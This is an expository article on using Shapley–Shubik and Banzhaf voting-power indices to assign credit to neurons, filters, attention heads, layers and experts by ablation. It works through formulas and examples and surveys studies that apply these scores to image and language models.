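# Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf Voting-Power Indices as Measures of Credit for Neurons and Attention Heads

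## Network components treated as voters

Voting-power indices measure how often a voter's choice decides the outcome of a vote. Their inventors designed them for committees and assemblies, often ones in which some members cast more votes than others. Neural network researchers use the same formulas to divide the credit for a network's output among its parts. They treat each part as a voter and switching it off as a "no" vote. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices dominate both fields, and they can give the same part of a network quite different scores.

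### Components and ablation

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers (parameters) set during training. A neuron is the smallest unit that researchers usually score. It multiplies each number it receives by a parameter, adds the results, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number. In convolutional networks that process images, a filter applies the same small grid of parameters at every position in the image and outputs a map of how strongly each position matches the grid. Attention heads are part of the transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. For each token, a head assigns proportions to the tokens in the text and outputs a mixture of their information in those proportions.

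The transformer's design makes it easy to remove one head and leave the rest in place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream, a running total to which every attention head and every MLP block (a layer of neurons that processes each token separately) adds its output. Later parts of the network take that total as their input. Removing a head therefore means leaving one term out of a sum. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) removes smaller units, single output dimensions within a head. A component is any part that gets a score, whether a neuron, a filter, a head, a whole layer or an expert (one of several parallel blocks among which some networks route each token). The number of possible voters depends heavily on which kind of component is scored. The small language models that Li and Subramani studied contain between 234 and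 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

Ablation means switching a component off, in zero ablation by setting its output to zero, and measuring the change in the network's output. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by multiplying each component's output by a gate that equals either 1 or 0, leaving the trained parameters unchanged. Such a gate is about as close as a network comes to a yes-or-no vote. To ablate a single attention head, the gate must come before the output projection, the final step in which a transformer layer mixes its heads' outputs, because zeroing channels after that step disturbs all the heads at once. On a controlled copying task, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this misplaced ablation with a correct one across 144 heads. The two sets of effects had a correlation of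 only 0.057 and shared none of their five most important heads.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into this average and the current input's deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation and keeps whatever the head contributes on every input. Critics of zero ablation usually object that zero is not a natural "off" value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zeros can push the network well outside its usual range of activations and make its outputs noisy. Performance may then drop because later layers receive unusual inputs, rather than because the network has lost something the component computed.

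Another method, resample ablation, replaces the removed component's output with its output on a different, randomly drawn input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using the constant that harms the network's performance least. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, finds that constant by starting from the component's mean output and adjusting it step by step until the network's error stops falling.

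The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five selected heads of the language model Llama-3.1-8B and found an average drop of 40.6% on grade-school word problems with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Ablating five random heads caused a drop of about 6%. In other experiments the choice matters a lot. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) used ablation to cut a model down to the parts that a task needs, and zero ablation disrupted the model so much that the reduced version had to keep more components. The mean ablations tried for *Thinking Sparks!*, by contrast, often had effects too small to distinguish one group of heads from another. Two researchers can therefore disagree about a component's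 importance because they ablated it differently, even if they use the same voting-power index.

Once there is an "off" position, the rest of the setup follows. Let N be the set of all n components. A coalition S is the set of components left switched on, with every component outside S ablated, and V(S) is the performance of the network in that state. Performance can mean accuracy, error, or the probability of one particular answer. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, scored image filters this way and did not retrain the network between coalitions, since even light retraining for every S would cost too much. The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S that lacks it is

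V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S).

Most ablation studies measure just one of these differences per component, the drop from the intact network, V(N) − V(N without i). This method, called single ablation, takes little compute. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT one by one in 2019 and found that most contributed very little. But a head that contributes little to an intact network may contribute a lot to a damaged one. Other components may also make up for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. A network with 234 components has more than 10⁷⁰ coalitions, and a component can have a different marginal contribution in each coalition that lacks it. Getting a single score requires choosing how to average these contributions.

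### Weighted voting and the two indices

In a weighted voting game, voter i casts wᵢ votes, and a motion passes if the votes in favour reach a quota q. The value function V(S) is 1 if the voters in S together reach the quota and 0 otherwise. A voter is decisive, or pivotal, for a coalition that loses without her and wins with her. Her marginal contribution to a coalition is 1 if she is pivotal for it and 0 otherwise.

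A voter's power can be very different from its share of the votes. Leech (2010), in *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies*, gives the example of three voters with weights 49, 49 and 2. If the quota is 51, any two of them can pass a motion and no one can pass it alone, so all three have equal power. If the quota is 52, the voter with 2 votes has no power, because 49 + 2 is one vote short. De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, in *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, describe a real case, the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community in 1958. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1, with a quota of 12. Luxembourg had no power, because its vote could decide the outcome only if the other votes in favor totaled exactly 11, which was impossible when every other member had an even number of votes.

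The analogy with networks is inexact in two ways. First, a network has no published voting weights or quota. The researcher can observe only V(S), so "quota" becomes a way of describing how much of the network must be working before a behaviour appears. Second, V(S) for a network usually takes many values, and it can fall when a component is added. Marginal contributions are therefore sometimes negative, as when an extra neuron lowers accuracy, whereas an extra vote in favour never defeats a motion.

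Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published their index in 1954, as an application to voting of a formula that Shapley had devised the year before for sharing out the gains of cooperation. Straffin (1988), in *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities*, reproduces their explanation. The members vote for a bill one after another, in random order, and whoever completes the majority gets the credit for passing it. The order might stand for enthusiasm, with the keenest supporters first. A voter's index is the share of all orders in which she is the pivotal one. For a general value function it becomes the Shapley value, a component's marginal contribution averaged over all orders of joining. Writing s for the number of components in S, and summing over all coalitions S that lack i,

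φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × ( V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ).

The factorials count the orders in which components can join. The s components before i can be arranged in s! ways and those after it in (n − s − 1)! ways, out of n! orders in all. If all the voters together can pass the motion, every order has exactly one pivotal voter, so the voters' Shapley–Shubik indices add up to one. In a network, the Shapley values add up to V(N) − V(∅), the difference in V between the intact network and the network with every component ablated.

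John Banzhaf, a lawyer, came to the subject in 1965 through the United States Supreme Court's rulings on equal representation. He saw no reason for the order of voting to matter and simply counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the result. Dividing that count by the number of combinations of the other voters' choices gives the Banzhaf value, in which every coalition has the same weight:

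βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ ( V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ).

*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces the idea behind the Banzhaf value to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist. The paper, which was overlooked for decades, considered voting in a world assembly. Penrose assumed that the other voters choose at random, and measured a voter's power by how far her chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. He stated that this excess is half her chance of being decisive, which is the Banzhaf value.

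Banzhaf values have no fixed total. In Leech's example at quota 51, each voter is decisive for two of the four possible coalitions of the others, so each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2 and the three values add up to 3/2. Dividing each value by the sum gives the normalised Banzhaf index, here 1/3 for everyone. Banzhaf never proposed this index. Felsenthal and Machover attribute it to his followers and warn that it discards information. For example, if four voters have weights 1, 1, 1 and 0 and the quota is 3, the first voter is decisive with probability 1/4 and her normalised share is 1/3. If the fourth voter's weight rises to 1 and the quota stays at 3, the first voter becomes decisive with probability 3/8, but her share falls to 1/4 because the total grows by a larger proportion than her own value. Similarly, an attention head can be decisive more often in one network or task than in another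 and still have a lower normalised score there, which a researcher comparing only normalised scores would miss.

Felsenthal and Machover see two different ideas of power behind the two formulas. Penrose and Banzhaf measured a voter's influence over the outcome, while Shapley and Shubik estimated a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. A network's accuracy resembles a prize in that researchers can divide it into shares that add up to the whole, but a researcher who wants to know how a head affects the output is asking about influence.

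### The keep probability

The two indices average the same marginal contributions and differ only in how much weight each coalition gets. One function makes the difference easy to see. Suppose that every component other than i stays on with probability t, independently of the rest, and write bᵢ(t) for the expected marginal contribution of i. A coalition of s other components then occurs with probability tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ, so

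bᵢ(t) = Σ tˢ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ × ( V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ).

At t = 1 everything else is on, and bᵢ(1) is single ablation. At t = 0 everything else is off, and bᵢ(0) is what the component achieves alone, V({i}) − V(∅). At t = 1/2 all coalitions of the others are equally likely, so bᵢ(1/2) is the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value is the average over all keep probabilities:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ bᵢ(t) dt.

Integrating the formula for bᵢ(t) one coalition at a time confirms this. The integral of tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ from 0 to 1 is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which is the Shapley weight.

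Guillermo Owen found this form in 1972. He extended V from sets to probabilities by letting component j be on with probability xⱼ and taking the expected value of V, which gives the multilinear extension. Its slope in the direction of xᵢ is the expected marginal contribution of i. The Banzhaf value is this slope at the point where every probability is one half, as *Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) shows. The Shapley value is the integral of the slope along the line where every probability equals the same value t. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) estimates Shapley values for a model's inputs by sampling coalitions at evenly spaced values of t. The two endpoints need no sampling because each involves a single known coalition.

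For voters, Philip Straffin reached the same result in 1977 by asking how people come to vote yes. Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, describes Straffin's two models. In the first, all voters share a single probability of voting yes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, as if they judged each bill by a common standard. A voter's chance of being decisive then equals her Shapley–Shubik index. In the second, each voter's probability is drawn independently, and her chance of being decisive equals the Banzhaf value. Leech adds that the independent probabilities need not be uniformly distributed, as long as they average one half. In a network, a common probability produces damage that is light throughout on some draws and heavy throughout on others, while independent probabilities leave about half of a large network running on nearly every draw.

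In BERT, which has 144 heads, single ablation tests a head with all 143 others on. The Banzhaf value turns each of the others on or off by a coin flip, so between 60 and 83 of them are nearly always on. The Shapley value gives every number of other heads on, from 0 to 143, the same chance. *Faith-Shap* (2022), a paper on scoring interactions, describes a wider family of indices that average along the same line, each with its own distribution over t.

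### A worked example

A game with four voters shows how far the scores can diverge. The quota is 4, one strong voter has weight 3, and three weak voters have weight 1 each. The strong voter needs at least one ally. The weak voters together reach only 3, so nothing passes without the strong voter. The strong voter corresponds to a hub, a component without which the network fails whatever else is present.

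When each of the other voters says yes with probability t, the strong voter is decisive unless all three weak voters say no, so its b(t) is 1 − (1 − t)³. A weak voter is decisive only if the strong voter says yes and both other weak voters say no, so its b(t) is t(1 − t)².

| Voter | b(t) | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Normalised Banzhaf index | Single ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (weight 3) | 1 − (1 − t)³ | 3/4 | 7/8 | 0.7 | 1 |
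| Each weak (weight 1) | t(1 − t)² | 1/12 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0 |

The Shapley values can be checked by counting orders. The strong voter is pivotal in every position except first, so its value is 3/4. A weak voter is pivotal only when it comes second and the strong voter comes first, which happens in one of every twelve orders. The Banzhaf values come from the eight possible coalitions of the other three voters. The strong voter's vote is decisive for seven of its eight coalitions, and each weak voter's vote is decisive for one.

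The strong voter's Banzhaf value of 7/8 is higher than her Shapley value, but her normalised Banzhaf index of 0.7 is lower. For each weak voter, both Banzhaf measures are higher than the Shapley value.

Single ablation gives each weak voter zero credit, because the strong voter still has two other allies. But removing all three weak voters makes the motion fail, just as removing the strong voter does. A weak voter's b(t) peaks at t = 1/3, where she is decisive about 15% of the time, and falls to zero as t approaches 1. A researcher who ablated these voters one at a time would correctly report the strong voter as essential but wrongly report the three weak ones as useless.

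In this game, single ablation and both indices at least rank the same voter as most important. In a real network, a few components may dominate the index scores even when ablating any single component has little effect.

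## The case for Shapley values

Supporters of Shapley values argue that a network's components produce its performance together, so credit for it should be divided fairly among them. They name four properties that a fair division should have, and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only his formula has all four. Since 2020, researchers have used the formula to score filters, attention heads, layers and experts.

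### Four properties of a fair division

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) states the properties formally. The first, which economists call efficiency, is that the scores must add up to the total, V(N) − V(∅). Game theorists usually assume that V(∅) is zero, but a network with every component ablated may still guess some answers correctly.

Symmetry requires exchangeable components to get equal scores. If V(S ∪ {i}) = V(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that lacks both, then φᵢ = φⱼ. A component that never changes the outcome, so that V(S ∪ {i}) = V(S) for every S, must get a score of zero. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of a neuron whose parameters are all zero. Scores must also add across measures of performance. If V = V₁ + V₂, a component's score under V must equal the sum of its scores under V₁ and V₂.

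This last property, additivity, lets researchers combine scores computed on separate data. Accuracy on a test set is an average over examples, so a component's score on the whole set is the average of its scores on the examples. Ghorbani and Zou imagine several hospitals that use the same model but cannot share patient data. Each hospital could score the neurons on its own patients, and the researchers could combine the scores without seeing any records. This works only if the performance measure adds up in the same way. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) sets V to 1 divided by perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. The value of V on two texts together is not the average of its values on each, so averaging a layer's scores from the two texts would not give its score on both.

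A three-player game in Rozemberczki and colleagues' survey illustrates that Shapley values add up to what all the players earn together. Alone, the players earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. Averaging each player's added earnings over the six orders of joining gives Shapley values of about 5.33, 8.33 and 11.33, which add up to 25. Single ablation gives 2, 4 and 7, which add up to 13, because any two players already earn most of what all three do. The Banzhaf values are 5.75, 8.75 and 11.75, which add up to 26.25, slightly more than the 25 earned.

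Ghorbani and Zou reproduce Shapley's proof for networks, and it makes clear what each property contributes. Take a group R of r components, and suppose V is 1 when all of them are on and 0 otherwise. Components outside R never change the outcome, so they get zero. Components inside R are exchangeable, so they get equal scores. The scores must add up to 1, so each member of R gets 1/r. Any value function with V(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such all-or-nothing functions, one for each possible group. The weight of a group R is

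c(R) = Σ (−1)^(r − |T|) × V(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of R and |T| is the number of components in T. Additivity then fixes every score: φᵢ is the sum of c(R)/r over all groups R that contain i.

Suppose that either of two heads alone raises accuracy by 40 points, and that both together also raise it by 40. Each head has weight 40, and the pair has weight 40 − 40 − 40 = −40. The Shapley value splits the pair's weight equally, so each head gets 40 − 20 = 20 points. Ablating one head at a time would give both heads zero, because the remaining head still raises accuracy by 40 points.

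Without the adding-up requirement, the members of R would still get equal scores, but nothing would determine their size. The Banzhaf value gives each member 1/2ʳ⁻¹, the chance that all the other members are on, and it has the other three properties. Ghorbani and Zou list only three desirable properties: zero for idle neurons, symmetry and additivity. They build adding up into the definition of the task, which is to partition V(N) among the neurons. The claim that only the Shapley value will do therefore depends on wanting a partition, which a researcher asking about influence may not want.

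### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou's main test case was Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. Computing exact Shapley values for so many components is impossible, so they estimated the values by sampling.

They use mean ablation, which replaces a filter's output with its average over a set of validation images. Starting from the intact network, they ablate the filters one by one in a random order, measuring accuracy on a random batch of 128 images after each removal. The drop in accuracy is the removed filter's marginal contribution to the coalition of filters still active. Removing filters in a random order is equivalent to adding them in the reverse order, so a filter's average drop over many sampled orders estimates its Shapley value. To save time, the algorithm stops following an order once accuracy falls below a threshold.

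Ghorbani and Zou mainly wanted to find the top 100 filters, so they did not need a precise value for every filter. They treat the choice of which filters to sample as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who wants to find the best slot machines in as few plays as possible. For each filter, the algorithm keeps a running average and a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the true value. It continues to sample only the filters whose intervals contain the 100th-largest average, because a filter whose interval lies entirely above or below that average is safely in or out of the top 100. The algorithm stops when no filters are left to sample.

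They compared this rule with plain sampling on SqueezeNet, a smaller image model with 2,976 filters. The bandit rule needed only 8.7% as many samples on average, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988. Even so, scoring Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

The scores for Inception-v3 were very uneven. Ablating the 10 highest-scoring filters reduced ImageNet accuracy from 74% to 38%, ablating the top 20 reduced it to 8%, and ablating the top 30 reduced it to chance. Ablating 20 random filters caused no change. More of the top 100 filters were in the early layers than in the later ones. The most important filters in the early layers detected simple contrasts, such as white against black or vertical stripes against smooth surfaces. Those in later layers responded to properties of the whole image, such as how colourful or crowded it was.

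Random removal is an easy baseline to beat when most filters matter little. Neuron conductance, then the leading alternative, is a harder baseline. It scores neurons from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. Reducing Inception-v3 to random guessing required removing about twice as many filters with the conductance ranking as with the Shapley ranking. The two methods needed similar amounts of computation.

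The same algorithm works for any measure of performance. To find filters that matter for one type of image, Ghorbani and Zou set V to the proportion of images of that type that the network recognised. They excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then removed the 40 highest-scoring of the rest. They did this separately for carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells, and each time the network became much worse at recognising that type while its overall accuracy stayed the same. One of the important filters for zebras detected diagonal stripes, and one for dumbbells detected people with visible arms, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them.

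Shapley rankings also did better here than rankings by parameter size, by the strength of a filter's output, or by single ablation. Removing the top 10 filters by Shapley value lowered recognition of carousels to 20%, compared with 64% for the top 10 by conductance. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, compared with 40% for conductance. The samples were small, with 25 test images per type, so 20% is five carousels and 64% is sixteen.

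Ghorbani and Zou also used negative scores to repair a model. They trained SqueezeNet to classify faces as male or female, and it was less accurate for women, especially black women. They set V to accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race, then removed the filters with the most negative values. On images not used for scoring, accuracy for black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance, many more than the Shapley repair removed, raised the average only to 88.7%. Performance on the original test faces fell slightly.

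Ghorbani and Zou's last experiment concerned adversarial attacks, which make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. V was the attacker's success rate minus accuracy on normal images. By additivity, a filter's score is its contribution to the attack minus its contribution to normal accuracy. Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the attack's success from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while normal accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. When filters were chosen by conductance instead, a similar reduction required removing 20 and lowered normal accuracy to 53.2%. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that removing filters does not defend against an attacker who knows which ones are missing and can design a new attack. But attacks designed on other networks also became less successful, by 37% on average, and they suggest that removing filters could be a quick repair against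 such attacks.

All these results come from convolutional image models introduced around 2016. They are good evidence that Shapley scores can find small groups of filters with large joint effects, including groups that single ablation ranks less well. They are weaker evidence for the Shapley weights in particular, because none of the competing rankings averaged marginal contributions over many coalitions. The advantage may come from that averaging, which the Banzhaf value also uses. Ghorbani and Zou note that Stier and colleagues had already used Shapley values in 2018 to prune fairly small networks.

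### Attention heads

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) applied the method to transformers. They studied XLM-R, a multilingual language model whose base version has 144 attention heads. Such models tend to get worse at each language as they learn more of them. Researchers usually blame limited capacity and add parameters. Held and Yang suspected that some heads specialise in particular languages and add noise when the model processes others, in which case removing those heads should help.

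Their value function was accuracy on 512 examples in the target language, minus accuracy with all heads off. The subtraction makes V(∅) zero, as the theory requires, but it cancels out of every marginal contribution, so it doesn't change any head's score. They used Ghorbani and Zou's sampling method with a different bandit rule. Because they wanted to find harmful heads, they stopped sampling a head as soon as its confidence interval lay above zero. They then removed every head whose interval lay entirely below zero, without retraining.

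For the first task, Held and Yang trained the model in English to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, then tested it in 15 languages. Removing between four and nine heads per language raised accuracy by 1.59 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.37 points in Swahili to 3.78 in Chinese. Removing the same number of heads by an earlier gradient-based ranking raised accuracy by about 0.4 points on average, and removing random heads usually lowered it.

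The second task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Pruning improved accuracy in 6 of 13 languages and found no heads to remove in the others. The largest gain was again in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. But removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3% on average, so about five of the twelve points did not depend on choosing the right heads.

Held and Yang give two practical reasons for choosing Shapley values over gradient-based scores. First, the gradient-based ranking uses only the size of a head's effect, so a very harmful head scores as highly as a very useful one, whereas Shapley values are negative for harmful heads. Second, Shapley values need no gradients, so researchers can switch heads fully on or off and measure accuracy directly. Banzhaf values and single ablation also have both of these advantages over gradients.

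They also compared the methods by removing more and more heads and tracking accuracy. Averaged over all stages, their Shapley ranking beat the gradient ranking by 0.6 points. The largest difference was 12.2 points, with 44% of the model left. But Shapley values from plain sampling, without the bandit rule or the shortcut for heavily damaged networks, did about one point worse than gradients on average. Estimation error can therefore cancel the benefit of a theoretically better score. Even with the shortcuts, Shapley values took about 100 times as much computation as gradients.

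A head's score can depend heavily on the data. The fifth head of layer six, for example, had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for all 14 other languages. In one Swahili example, it linked the endings of two forms of "I live". Its removal probably explains much of why removing a set of heads chosen on English data also improved results in other languages.

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used Shapley values to study grammar rather than to improve a model. They tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, each with 144 attention heads, on sentence pairs covering 67 grammatical patterns. Each pair has one grammatical sentence, such as "Many girls insulted themselves", and one ungrammatical sentence, such as "Many girls insulted herself". They lightly trained each model to choose the grammatical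 sentence, then computed a Shapley value for every head on each pattern.

Fekete and Bjerva grouped patterns that relied on similar heads into ten clusters per model. Six clusters largely matched between BERT and RoBERTa, and many resembled categories that linguists already use. For example, rules about words such as "himself" and "herself" mostly fell into the same cluster. Other clusters were more mixed, including one in BERT that contained 25 of the 67 patterns, from nine different categories.

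To check the clusters, Fekete and Bjerva zero-ablated the ten highest-scoring heads for one pattern and tested the model on the other patterns. If patterns in a cluster use the same heads, accuracy should fall more within the cluster than outside it. The difference was significant in three of the six shared clusters, compared with two cases among 125 random clusters. In the other three, the relevant processing may involve more heads than the top ten. They acknowledge the usual objection to zero ablation, that the zeros themselves may cause some of the drop in accuracy. Their analysis compares profiles of scores and does not divide up a total, so it gives little reason to prefer Shapley values over Banzhaf values.

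### Layers and experts

It matters more that scores add up to the total when researchers report them as percentages of it. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) scored layers in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They treated each layer's attention and feed-forward parts as separate components. The feed-forward part is the MLP block or, in Mixtral, a set of experts. V was accuracy on six sets of questions about reading, science and common sense.

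In each model, a few components near the input received a large share of the credit. The three highest-scoring components had 29.1% of the total in Llama 3 8B, 37.0% in Llama 3 70B and 37.5% in Mixtral. An equal division among Llama 3 8B's 64 components would have given three of them less than 5%. The top three always included the attention and feed-forward parts of the first layer. Zhang and colleagues call these components cornerstone layers. Removing one often reduced a model to random guessing, while removing any other component usually had little effect.

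The agreement between Shapley values and single ablation here is less impressive than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues limited the computation by sampling only networks missing up to four neighbouring components, which differ little from networks missing one. They acknowledge that this inflates the values but expect it to preserve the ranking. The percentages are therefore shares of the estimated scores, not an exact division of the model's accuracy.

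In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues scored Mixtral's experts individually using multi-perturbation Shapley-value analysis. Alon Keinan and colleagues introduced this method in 2004 to infer what each part of a nervous system does from the effects of damaging several parts at once.

Mixtral has 32 layers with eight experts each, 256 in all, and uses two experts per layer for each token. Dixit and colleagues tested it on arithmetic with large numbers, identifying languages and naming capital cities. They removed experts in 1,000 random orders, which took almost nine days on one GPU. The early layers mattered for every task. Beyond those, arithmetic depended mostly on the middle layers, while naming capitals depended mostly on the first and last layers.

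One expert in the first layer stood out on every task. Removing it alone caused a 16% drop from an average accuracy of 87.8%. Removing the other seven experts in that layer had no significant effect, so this expert does nearly all of the layer's essential work.

They next tested whether the scores from simple arithmetic would predict which experts mattered for grade-school word problems, of which Mixtral solved about 65%. Removing the lowest-scoring expert raised accuracy slightly. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts, more than a quarter of the total, lowered it by 14%. Removing just one of the highest-scoring experts did about as much damage, which shows that the experts differed greatly in importance. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The ranking therefore held up on a new task, which is stronger evidence than a test on the task that produced the scores.

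Dixit and colleagues extended Shapley values to outputs with many parts, such as images. The formula uses only sums and differences, so it can be applied to each pixel separately to map where a component contributes. They applied this method to 1,987 filters in a network that generates faces. Filters in early layers affected large features of the face, while those in later layers affected edges and textures. Removing a group of filters responsible for brown hair made the network generate blond people. Removing a group responsible for teeth produced realistic faces with closed lips, so the rest of the network could partly make up for the loss.

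### Regularisation, hubs and the index of distributed computation

Dixit and colleagues also trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, to test whether training affects how evenly credit is spread. They compared networks with and without regularisation, a penalty on large parameters during training. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of the parameters and pushes many of them towards zero, while L2 regularisation penalises their squares. Every network reached more than 90% accuracy.

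Regularisation concentrated the credit in a small number of neurons. In networks with 200 hidden neurons (those between the input and output), removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced regularised networks to chance, while an unregularised network still got about half the digits right. The effect was stronger for L1 than for L2. Removing the other 160 neurons made no difference to the regularised networks and slightly harmed the unregularised one. With L1 regularisation in particular, a few neurons helped recognise many different digits while most did very little. Dixit and colleagues call these few neurons hubs, but because the test removed 40 neurons together, it does not show that they are hubs in the stricter sense of components without which the network always fails.

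To measure this concentration, they propose an index of distributed computation, D. Let cᵢ be the contribution of neuron i and n the number of neurons. Then

pᵢ = cᵢ² / Σ cⱼ²

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n.

The numerator of D is entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread. D is 1 when all neurons have contributions of the same size, and 0 when one neuron has all the credit.

D was higher without regularisation at every network size, and it fell as networks grew. It was highest for the digit 9 and lowest for the digit 1, which is a straight line and presumably takes fewer neurons to recognise. The size of a neuron's parameters correlated strongly with its Shapley value under L1 regularisation, but there was almost no correlation in unregularised networks with up to about 50 neurons. Ranking neurons by parameter size takes much less computation, but it may therefore work for some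 networks and fail badly for others.

The index makes credit look more concentrated than the scores do because it squares them first. In the four-voter game from the previous section, the strong voter has a Shapley value of 3/4 and each weak voter has 1/12. Squaring turns this ratio of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, and D is 0.14. With the unsquared values, it would be 0.60. Squaring the Banzhaf values of 7/8 and 1/8 gives a D of 0.20. Squaring also removes the sign, so a harmful neuron counts the same as a helpful one of equal size. A moderate lead for one neuron can produce a low D, so a low value is a reason to check the individual scores.

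### Recent work on language models

Mixtral and Llama 3 date from 2023 and 2024, and much larger models have appeared since. The main obstacle to scoring them is the amount of computation required. For a model with 32 layers, *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* puts the exact calculation at 32 × 2³² evaluations. Storing and reusing results would reduce this to one evaluation per coalition, which is still more than four billion evaluations.

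*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) replaces most of the evaluations with predictions. It first measures the language model's performance with various sets of layers removed, then trains a small neural network to predict performance from a list of which layers are on. The predictor needs so little compute that it can estimate as many marginal contributions as the sampling requires. The method then removes the layers with the lowest estimated Shapley values. However, any error the predictor makes about untested coalitions carries over into the scores.

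Another solution is to have fewer players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the importance of a single attention head among its query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the value determines what information it takes. Three players have only eight coalitions, so the method can calculate the Shapley values exactly. An input counts as "on" when it comes from the original prompt and "off" when it comes from an altered one. The three Shapley values add up to the difference between the head's result with all three inputs on and its result with all three off. This is clearly useful here because the method needs to split a known total.

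Two other papers from 2026 build directly on the earlier studies. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* uses Ghorbani and Zou's estimation methods to find important neurons in models that learn a series of tasks. *SHAPE* studies removing experts and, like the other studies, considers them in coalitions.

In some papers, the "Shapley values" of attention heads measure something quite different from the heads' contributions to the model's output. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) computes them for a separate classifier, which uses measurements of a language model's heads to predict whether the model's answer is correct. A high score means that a head's measurement helps the classifier's prediction. The calculation never ablates a head in the language model, so a high score doesn't mean that the head helped to produce the answer.

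Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, scores the heads of two small language models, GPT-2 and TinyLlama. For each head, he records which token receives the most attention. His V for a coalition is the entropy of these records, which measures how varied they are, rather than the model's performance. He then approximates Shapley values using only single heads and pairs. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads from GPT-2 raised its perplexity on word problems from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing heads at random raised it to about 38.0. When he removed about 12% of heads or fewer, random removal sometimes did better.

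The calculation also has a sign error. Under Bouchaffra's own general formula, the term for a pair of heads should be their joint entropy minus the sum of their separate entropies, which is zero or negative. He uses the opposite sign, so a head whose records overlap heavily with those of other heads gains credit for that overlap when it should lose credit. The pruning result may still be useful, but it is not evidence about Shapley values.

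## The case for Banzhaf values

Lloyd Shapley's uniqueness proof depends on requiring the scores to add up to V(N) − V(∅). Supporters of Banzhaf values drop that requirement and give every coalition the same weight. Their arguments began in the voting literature, and later work in mathematics and machine learning added reasons that apply more directly to networks.

### Coleman's objections

In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman criticised the Shapley–Shubik index because he saw little basis for treating a vote as an ordering of the voters (Leech 2001, *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*). The ordering makes a coalition's weight depend on its size. With ten voters, the empty coalition has a Shapley weight of 1/10, while each coalition of four other voters has a weight of 1/1,260. If the aim is to measure how often a voter can turn defeat into victory, it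 is hard to see why the empty coalition should count 126 times as much.

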